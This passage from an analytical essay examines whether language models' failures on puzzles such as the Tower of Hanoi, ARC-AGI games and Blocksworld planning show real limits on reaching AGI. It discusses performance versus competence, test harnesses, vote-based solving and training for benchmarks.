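Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and lose details such as the exact curve of a line. They trained a small model on 1,400 similar questions to see whether it would improve. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but it got slightly worse at following lines and paths, which are especially hard to put into words. This fits their explanation, although results from one small model can't confirm it. If they are right, many of these failures come from how the models process images and are weak evidence of how well the models reason about text problems.

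### Does a model have a mental age?

People often express results like these as ages. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that most of the models in BabyVision scored below the average three-year-old. A reader could easily conclude that a model has the mind of a three-year-old, or of a seven-year-old if it does better on another test.

Psychologists introduced the idea of mental age in the early twentieth century. A child has a mental age of seven if they score as well as the average seven-year-old on a set of tests. One number can usefully summarize children's abilities because those abilities tend to grow together. A child who is learning fractions can usually count the objects in a picture.

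The models' abilities don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o solved verbal analogies about as well as adults, but did worse than eight-year-olds when it had to apply a letter-string rule to unfamiliar symbols. GPT 5.3 made no mistakes on fractions in LEVANTE-bench, but could not tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. Performance can be uneven even within a narrow skill. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83% right on one type of question about tracing lines and 13% on another, while adults got at least 89% on both.

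Researchers could still average a model's scores and look up the age at which children have the same average, but that age would depend on which tasks they included. The same model would look years older on a test with more vocabulary and less mental rotation.

A mental age also suggests a path of development. Most five-year-olds who copy a grid will stop within a few years, and psychologists know roughly which skills come next. Models have no such timetable. A new model may stop copying grids without learning to count blocks, or it may do both at once.

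Marcus compares language models with a seven-year-old on one puzzle, and doesn't claim that they have a mental age. Failing that puzzle doesn't mean a model is less capable than a seven-year-old in general. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success with Dutch analogies shows only that it was better at them than 12-year-olds.

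## How test conditions change the result

A model that fails the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi may lack the necessary ability, or it may have it and fail because of how the researchers set up the test. Researchers have changed the instructions, examples or tools in several experiments to find out which.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish a solver's performance, which is what it does in a given test, from its competence, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence in their own language still knows the grammar but couldn't hold the whole sentence in memory.

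Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who study machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, while those who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they didn't know this, perhaps only because they can't control their hands well.

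A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might only mean they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, so it was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

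Firestone's examples of machines come mostly from image recognition. Some networks, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same list, those people agreed with the networks' seemingly absurd choices more often than chance would predict. The equivalent for the Tower of Hanoi would be to make adults list all 255 moves for eight discs without seeing any discs, and to fail them at the first mistake.

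Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but they did no better than guessing, or barely better, when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability. That conclusion applies to one design of network, and other designs may not share the problem.

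### Giving models the preparation that people had

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers often warn that a model may succeed without real competence, but rarely allow that it may fail despite having some. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability.

In 2023, Andrew Lampinen studied nested sentences such as "The cat that the dogs that the boy owns chase is hungry." Here "chase" has to agree with "dogs", even though "boy" is nearer. Lakretz and colleagues had earlier found that people handled difficult agreements like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing to explain the task.

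The models had done worse than people on the original sentences, but after Lampinen added a few examples to their prompts, they did as well as people or better. They could also handle sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

A few examples are hardly enough to teach a model English grammar, so they probably showed the models what the researchers wanted them to do, as the training had done for the people. Misunderstanding the task is less likely to explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi, because its rules take only a few lines to state and the models had probably seen the puzzle in their training data.

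### Small models and young children

Psychologists who study children use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it should measure. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would not detect that they understand it.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands affect weaker models most, as they seem to affect younger children most. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

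In one comparison, the researchers tested language models on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so they could check directly whether it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also asked the models which sentence was more grammatical, to be answered with 1 or 2. Both methods test grammar, but the second also requires a model to understand the question and connect its choice with a number.

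The direct method generally produced better results, and the difference tended to be smaller in larger models. Hu and Frank measured it in log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. For example, suppose a small model gets 80% right by the direct method and 50% when it has to answer the question. The gap is

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39.

For a larger model with 95% and 90%, it would be

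ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

The researchers found a similar pattern when models had to predict the last word of a passage or solve analogies made of digits. When they tested one model on these two tasks at ten stages of its training, its abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

The evidence on grammar is weaker than the rest. The effect of size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families showed little change. In a fourth task, on questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect was not significant. Unlike models such as those in the Apple study, none of these models were trained to follow instructions, so answering questions was unusually awkward for them. These results are therefore a better reason to doubt the failures of small models than those of the leading models of 2025.

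Hu and Frank also distinguish a test's difficulty from its demands. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while rewriting the sums as stories changes its demands. Extra discs in the Tower of Hanoi lengthen the list of moves, which adds a side demand if the puzzle is meant to test understanding, but adds difficulty if it is meant to test faultless execution.

### Other obstacles inside the model

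A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering, without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needs larger jars for glow sticks because something is too big. With only a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars". With more, it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer. Only the number of repetitions had changed, so the early failure didn't mean that the model was unable to solve the problem. The 10-token limit in the experiment with children and letter strings may have hidden the models' abilities in a similar way.

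One process in a network can also interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, can learn a general method but still do badly on new sums for a while, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model has no real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They accept that a model that had only memorised a list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on new ones. But an unfamiliar method that works for any numbers should count. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that follows the rule about moving the smallest disc on every other turn can solve a tower of any size, even if most people plan their moves differently. A program has to work as people do only if the aim is to explain human thought, as it was for Simon and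 Newell.

The human side of the comparison can be biased too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, and complains that critics rarely examine how researchers choose and score the human subjects. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related question of why we should not excuse a model's mistakes as lapses of performance if we excuse people's. Marcus's seven-year-old is bright, patient and well practised, which is a rather idealised standard for a model that gets one attempt and fails if it makes a single mistake.

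### Writing a program instead of a list

Asking for a program can reduce the demands of the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. He reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

Listing all 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 330,000 tokens, at 10 tokens per move. Models that wrote a recursive program to generate the moves needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, because the program is only a few lines long.

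The models in this test only wrote the code. A computer running it would make the moves and keep track of the discs. That would still be true if a model could run the program, though the model could then check the output and correct its code.

Marcus thinks any introductory student should be able to write this program, and Lawsen's limited evidence suggests the models could too. But the program is a standard textbook example, so both a student and a model may have memorized it. A version that starts with discs scattered over all three pegs would better test whether either could work out a program for themselves.

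### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took a different approach. They solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and a language model produced every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and a program that called it again and again. Each move went as follows:

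1. The program sent the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for finding the next move.
2. The model wrote out some working, then gave one move and the position after it.
3. The program threw the response away if it was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Otherwise, it counted the answer as a vote.
4. The program collected responses until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It then used that position for the next request.

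The researchers told the model in the prompt to move the smallest disc on every other turn, so it didn't have to discover this method. It also didn't have to remember anything from one request to the next. It still had to apply the rules itself. The program checked that each new position listed all 20 discs exactly once, but not whether the move was legal.

Voting makes a large difference over so many moves. Suppose the model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent, and all its wrong answers on a given move are the same, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the probability of completing s moves without an error is

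P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For responses of normal length, the model's error rate was roughly 1 in 1,000. The table shows what the formula gives for that rate.

| Lead needed | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|
| 1 vote, so the first answer wins | About 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Voting only works if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In an earlier check, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won. The correct move was to take disc 2 from the right peg, but in some responses the model read the peg's list from the wrong end and treated disc 14 as the top disc.

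Long responses were more likely to be wrong. Of those over about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was incorrect. In one, the model failed to account for disc 1 being on top of disc 2, listed three legal moves where the method should leave only one, and repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the token limit. A long response here usually meant that the model's reasoning was already confused, although more room to work often helps a model.

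The error rate for a single move stayed about the same as the researchers added discs. In the Apple study, by contrast, models made mistakes earlier in larger puzzles, even during identical sequences of moves. The difficulty in the larger puzzles therefore seems to come from producing the moves in one long text, not from the moves themselves. This fits Raju and Netrapalli's theory of accumulated errors. *LEAD* (2026) similarly explains that it uses single-move requests for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping because discarding the earlier text prevents errors from accumulating in it.

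A model that makes an error on 1 in 1,000 moves would complete the 255 moves for eight discs about 77% of the time without any voting (0.999^255 ≈ 0.77). So a supplied method and a fresh prompt for each move might together be enough to prevent the collapse at eight discs. Neither the algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied nor the shorter requests that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used prevented it alone.

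Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not the insight needed to find a method. They add that models most often suggest this same method when nobody supplies one, so a model could probably have provided it. It's less clear whether a model could divide up an unfamiliar problem. In a preliminary experiment, models broke multiplication problems into smaller parts themselves and voted on the results, scoring 100% with five-digit numbers and about 95% with six-digit ones.

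### Discs, computers and voting programs

Children and students also get help with the Tower of Hanoi. The table shows how the work is divided in each case.

| Solver | Who finds the method? | Who keeps track of the discs? | Who chooses the moves? | Who catches slips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with wooden discs | The child | The discs themselves | The child | The child or an adult |
| Student with a computer | The student, perhaps from a lesson | The computer | The computer, following the program | The student, by testing the program |
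| Model listing every move | The model | The model | The model | The model, if it checks its working |
| Model writing a program | The model, perhaps from its training data | The computer | The computer, following the program | Nobody, unless the model can run the program |
| Model in the study by Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers | The model, one move at a time | The model, following the method | The surrounding program, by counting votes |

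Wooden discs help a child a great deal, but they don't show which move to make. Su and colleagues gave their two models the closest equivalent, a report of the current position after each move, but both still did badly.

A student's computer does much more of the solving. If we let the student use one, we have no good reason to forbid the model from using one, unless the test is meant to measure how well the solver works without tools. In that case, the student should also have to list the moves.

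In the 20-disc experiment, someone else had chosen the method and divided the problem into steps for the model, which is help that neither the child nor the student gets. The model's success is therefore little evidence of whether it could plan a solution. It does show that a small model could apply the rules correctly to almost any position when it had only one move to make.

### When the help solves the puzzle

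Any solver can pass with enough help. If a prompt contained all 255 moves, a model could copy them out, and the result would not show whether it could solve the puzzle. Help is fair when it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, so a tool that records the position is fair in a test of planning but not in a test of memory.

A memory aid doesn't always reduce reasoning errors. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played a deduction game with a table that recorded which possibilities remained. The table substantially improved their play over long games, but GPT-4o mini, which still had to do the reasoning itself, drew false conclusions at about the same rate with or without it.

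Giving a model a tool can make its answers more accurate while making its reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without a tool for running code. The tool raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models tended to rely too much on its output and reason less deeply. The more often they used it, the less coherent their reasoning became. A correct answer from a model with tools is therefore better evidence of what the whole system can do than of how well the model reasons.

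Researchers can also keep changing a prompt until the model passes. Suppose a model solves half of all puzzles whatever the wording, and researchers try 20 wordings on separate sets of 25 puzzles. The chance that at least one wording scores 17 or more out of 25 is about 67%. If they publish only that result, readers will see an accuracy of at least 68%, when the model's true accuracy is 50%. The researchers can avoid this by using one set of puzzles to choose a wording and reporting its score on another set.

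A real improvement from a new prompt can be interpreted in more than one way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can answer questions about what other people believe but don't use that knowledge when they act. The ability might be missing, present but unused until prompted, or unconnected to the part of the model that chooses actions. Prompts that improve performance support the second explanation, but they also show that the model needed prompting, which matters when judging how well it can work alone.

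A model's defenders can always propose another change to the test, so the distinction between performance and competence is useful only if some result would count against the model. Firestone accepts that an even more accommodating test might one day reveal an ability in a system that has failed every earlier one, but each fair test it fails makes this less likely. Millière and Rathkopf recommend also looking inside the model to see whether an obstacle is causing the failure.

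### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can't always make the conditions identical for people and models, but they can report the differences. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, stress that the human side needs the same rigour as the machine side. For a puzzle test, a fair comparison should do the following:

- State before the test which ability the puzzle should measure.
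- Give people and models equivalent instructions, examples, practice and feedback, or report how these differed.
- Allow both the same kinds of notes, tools and views of the current position.
- Give both enough time or tokens, and report how many attempts reached the limit.
- Ask both for the same kind of answer, score mistakes in the same way and report where the first mistake occurred.
- Describe the people who took part, including their number, their age and whether they already knew the puzzle.
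- Say what the model did, what any surrounding program did and what the researchers supplied.
- Report how many prompts the researchers tried, and test the chosen one on new puzzles.

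## Puzzle scores followed over time

Marcus's last premise is partly a prediction. If current methods of building language models can't produce an ability that AGI needs, later models built the same way should keep failing the puzzles that test for it. Two sets of puzzles have long enough records to check this: the ARC-AGI series, which its designers meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes block stacking.

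### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for Chollet's original 2019 grid puzzles, rose slowly for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks. The record was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. With far more computation, at an estimated $20,000 per task, it scored 88%.

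The long failure did reveal a limit in one sense, since language models that don't reason at length still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A critic who predicted in 2020 that larger models alone would not solve the puzzles was right. But it was wrong to predict that no language model ever would, because reasoning models are language models too.

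The foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the format, removed tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and added tasks aimed at the weaknesses of reasoning models.

In one of the new tasks, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key to the rest of the grid. If the key has a red rectangle with two holes and a blue one with three, the solver must colour all shapes with two holes red and all those with three blue. The solver has to realise from the examples alone that the rectangles stand for something. ARC Prize (2025) found that models looked for symmetry and tried mirroring the shapes, but did not treat the rectangles as symbols.

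In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted this result as evidence against very near-term AGI. By the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9%, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, reports both scores, and its author writes that 85% was higher than expected. The forecast that AGI was not very near may still have been right, even though models went on to score much higher on the benchmark cited as evidence for it.

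### Which people solved every task?

ARC Prize lists human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, but it also reports that the average person scored 60% on the same tests.

The foundation paid 407 members of the public to work on candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for each task they solved. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one part of it, within two attempts. The 100% therefore reflects how the tasks were selected, not any one person's score.

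About nine or ten people tried each task, so even a hard task had a fair chance of passing. If each of ten people has a probability q of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ − 10q(1 − q)⁹.

For a task that only one person in five can solve, this is about 62%. Based on the foundation's chart, the LessWrong post estimates that people solved, on average, 53% or less of the hidden tasks the foundation uses to score models. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 had roughly matched the average test-taker while the official table showed it 47 points behind people.

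The averages may understate what people can do. Because the sessions had a time limit and a bonus for each solution, participants could earn more by skipping hard tasks than by working through them. But 60% is a better estimate than 100% of an ordinary adult's score under these conditions. None of these figures cover children.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the single grids with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and acts by pressing a few keys or clicking cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

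The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. If a model completes a level in a actions, and the median person who completed it needed h, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the test stops it at that point. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of internal computation without losing marks, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

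Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it rarely managed even the introductory level efficiently. (This figure uses the slightly easier scoring that ARC Prize adopted in April 2026. The original standard was the second-best player on each level, which made a lucky run count for too much.)

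ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic momom2 likens contrasting 100% for humans with under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result.

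That is too harsh, since the tests do establish that some untrained people can solve every game, though not that most people can. The selection also makes ARC Prize's scoring of models stricter. People who failed a level don't count towards its median, so a model has to match those who succeeded.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

Two months after the release, the scores had not improved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook new games for ones from their training, and they could complete a level without learning from it. These failures are similar to what Marcus says about neural networks and unfamiliar cases.

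In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary that month, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, raised the possibility that such low results were "a fleeting artifact" that better memory would remove. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Many readers saw a different figure for Astra, 99.9%. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each new position, passes its chosen action to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

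The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Condensing matters because each position has 4,096 cells, and a model that keeps many positions in full soon runs out of room.

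ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning effort it asked Astra to use.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The increase from 62.7% to 99.9% therefore comes from testing the same model under a different condition, not from progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

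Even so, the harness doesn't fully explain Astra's score, since Astra made much better use of this kind of help than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes adding similar features for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But even if the features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games, it would have scored only about 23%.

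Whether such help is fair depends on where it comes from. In earlier tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general features available to every customer. People remember earlier moves as they play, so the Provider Adapter result is arguably closer to the human conditions. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

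ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

PlanBench has a longer record because its creators have tested new models on it since 2022. Its main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. The disguise serves the same purpose as the invented alphabets in the letter-string experiments.

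*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best model without long reasoning, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems. No model of that kind solved as many as 5% of the disguised ones. A preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with the 78% that people solved on puzzles from the same source. It solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, and 37.3% when the researchers invented new names at random. On 110 larger problems with up to 20 blocks, it solved 23.6%.

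Those results suggested that o1 had improved a great deal but still depended on familiar words and small puzzles. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested for both weaknesses on newly generated problems. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a checking program rejected any plan with an invalid step. The table shows how many of 45 problems each model solved, and how many the best of three conventional planning programs solved.

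| Solver | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best planning program | 29 | 29 |

R1, one of the models that collapsed in the Apple study, lost most of its score when the names changed, while the newest Gemini models lost little or nothing. Across all eight kinds of planning problem, R1 solved 41% fewer problems with the names changed, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer.

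The improvement is not uniform. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, but much weaker results for GPT-5.4 unless it had help from additional software. Older models also still do worse on disguised problems. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems, and the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Their introduction describes language models as unreliable planners and cites results from 2023, but that description fits the model they tested better than the strongest ones.

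Corrêa and colleagues did not include the Tower of Hanoi, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models would still fail at eight discs. But the results show that a model can write a long plan with no invalid steps. Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 for a problem about lifts. Some of these problems are repetitive, but so is the Tower of Hanoi once the solver knows the rule.

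### Better models, or models trained for the test?

A rising score can mean that models have become better at solving unfamiliar problems, that developers trained them for a test they knew about, or that the surrounding software improved.

Training a model for a known puzzle is easy when a program can generate examples and check the answers. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) generated 9,132 Blocksworld tasks and used 70% of them to train a model. The same method works for grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check, perhaps millions of times. The model need never see the hidden test tasks, because it has practised on so many like them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition, and the winning team had trained a small model partly on artificial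 tasks.

The foundation believes that something similar happened with the leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is correct for ARC-AGI, but the test presents colours as numbers without explaining the code, so the model must have seen such puzzles in training. This shows familiarity with the format, but not how much of the score depended on it.

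Familiarity may matter less than one would expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised disguised planning problems from their structure alone, but only for Blocksworld and three of the other seven kinds. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt it much more on the four kinds it never recognised. But it solved seven fewer disguised problems in both groups, falling from 141 to 134 on the kinds it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 on the kinds it did.

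Solving a puzzle indicates general ability only if the solver hasn't specialised in that puzzle. Practice in itself is fair, and Marcus's seven-year-old also solves the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But a child who has played a game for an afternoon hasn't specialised in it the way a model trained on a million variants has.

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

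| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | Model and puzzles | The effect of the software | Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% |
| The model | Harness and puzzles | Improvement in the model, including any training for the test | GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra: 7.8% to 62.7% |
| The names in the puzzle | Model and structure | Dependence on familiar wording | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 and 231 of 360 planning problems |
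| The puzzles, with new ones of the same kind and difficulty | Model and harness | Dependence on training for the test | Needs puzzles that no developer could have anticipated |

The last comparison is the hardest to make. ARC Prize tried to build it into ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the games hidden and making them unlike the public ones. Astra is therefore unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it could still have trained on many invented games in the same format, with the same grid, colours and keys. A stronger test would give Astra and a new group of people games in a different format, written after Astra's training ended. If Astra's advantage disappeared, it probably came from training for the original format.

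For now, the planning results are the best evidence of general improvement, because newer models did better on fresh problems without tools, and their scores fell less when the names in the problems changed. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest general improvement, but developers had known the format since the July 2025 preview.

These records give little reason to treat an embarrassing failure as a lasting limit. Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, but they matched the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within about nine months, and Astra passed the human standard on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. These failures are not a random sample, though, because ARC Prize designs each test around what current models can't do. The first scores are therefore bound to be low, and developers then work on a closely watched target. Failures that attract less attention may last longer.

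When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. It repeated this caution about Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people face.

A failure can reasonably count for more than a success. Suppose a system close to AGI would pass a test 90% of the time and a system far from it would pass 50% of the time. A failure then divides by five the odds that the system is close (0.1/0.5), while a success multiplies them by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5). But anyone who took the scores of May 2026 as a sign that AGI was remote has to count the scores of September as at least some evidence against that.

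## What follows about AGI

A language model's failure on a puzzle does not by itself show that the model is not AGI, that the approach behind it cannot produce AGI, or that AGI is far off.

| Conclusion | What must be true besides the failure |
|---|---|
| This system is not AGI | An AGI could do the task under the conditions of the test |
| This approach cannot produce AGI | An AGI could do the task, and no amount of training, scale or tools will enable systems of this kind to do it |
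| AGI is far off | Progress with present methods and the search for better ones will both be slow |

Marcus calls the chances that models like Claude and o3 will reach AGI "truly remote," but he thinks other approaches may do better, so his remark does not imply that AGI is far off.

### Whether an AGI must solve the puzzle

If an AGI must be able to solve a puzzle under the test conditions, then a system that can't is not an AGI. Whether an AGI must be able to solve it depends on the definition of AGI. This argument settled little in June 2025, when few people claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an AGI.

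François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By that standard, listing 255 moves with a familiar rule is a poor test because it requires no new skill. Failing to apply a simple letter-string rule to an invented alphabet would be much stronger evidence against a model's intelligence. Success on that task would be weaker evidence of intelligence if the model had needed a million practice examples where a child needs a few.

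*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that can match the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It divides these abilities into ten groups, including knowledge, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory. Each group is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

Planning is worth one point, which GPT-5 earned. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that uses only direct flights and leaves time to meet a friend. GPT-5 missed 43 points, including 22 for memory and only three for reasoning about new problems. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

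GPT-5 therefore fell short of this definition mostly for reasons unrelated to puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. The definition covers abilities that well-educated people often have, and nobody has shown that such people can often list 255 moves without a mistake. Failing a four-block stacking puzzle would be a better reason to withhold the point for planning, since most adults in Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment could solve puzzles of about that size.

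The definition requires all 100 points, so a system that lacks a single ability is not AGI, though it may still seem almost as close as it would with that ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets great strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine groups and none in the tenth would score 90. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both that system and GPT-5 a zero.

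The definition also does not specify whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A model that solves a puzzle only after a researcher finds the right wording might therefore pass or fail, depending on how the definition is read.

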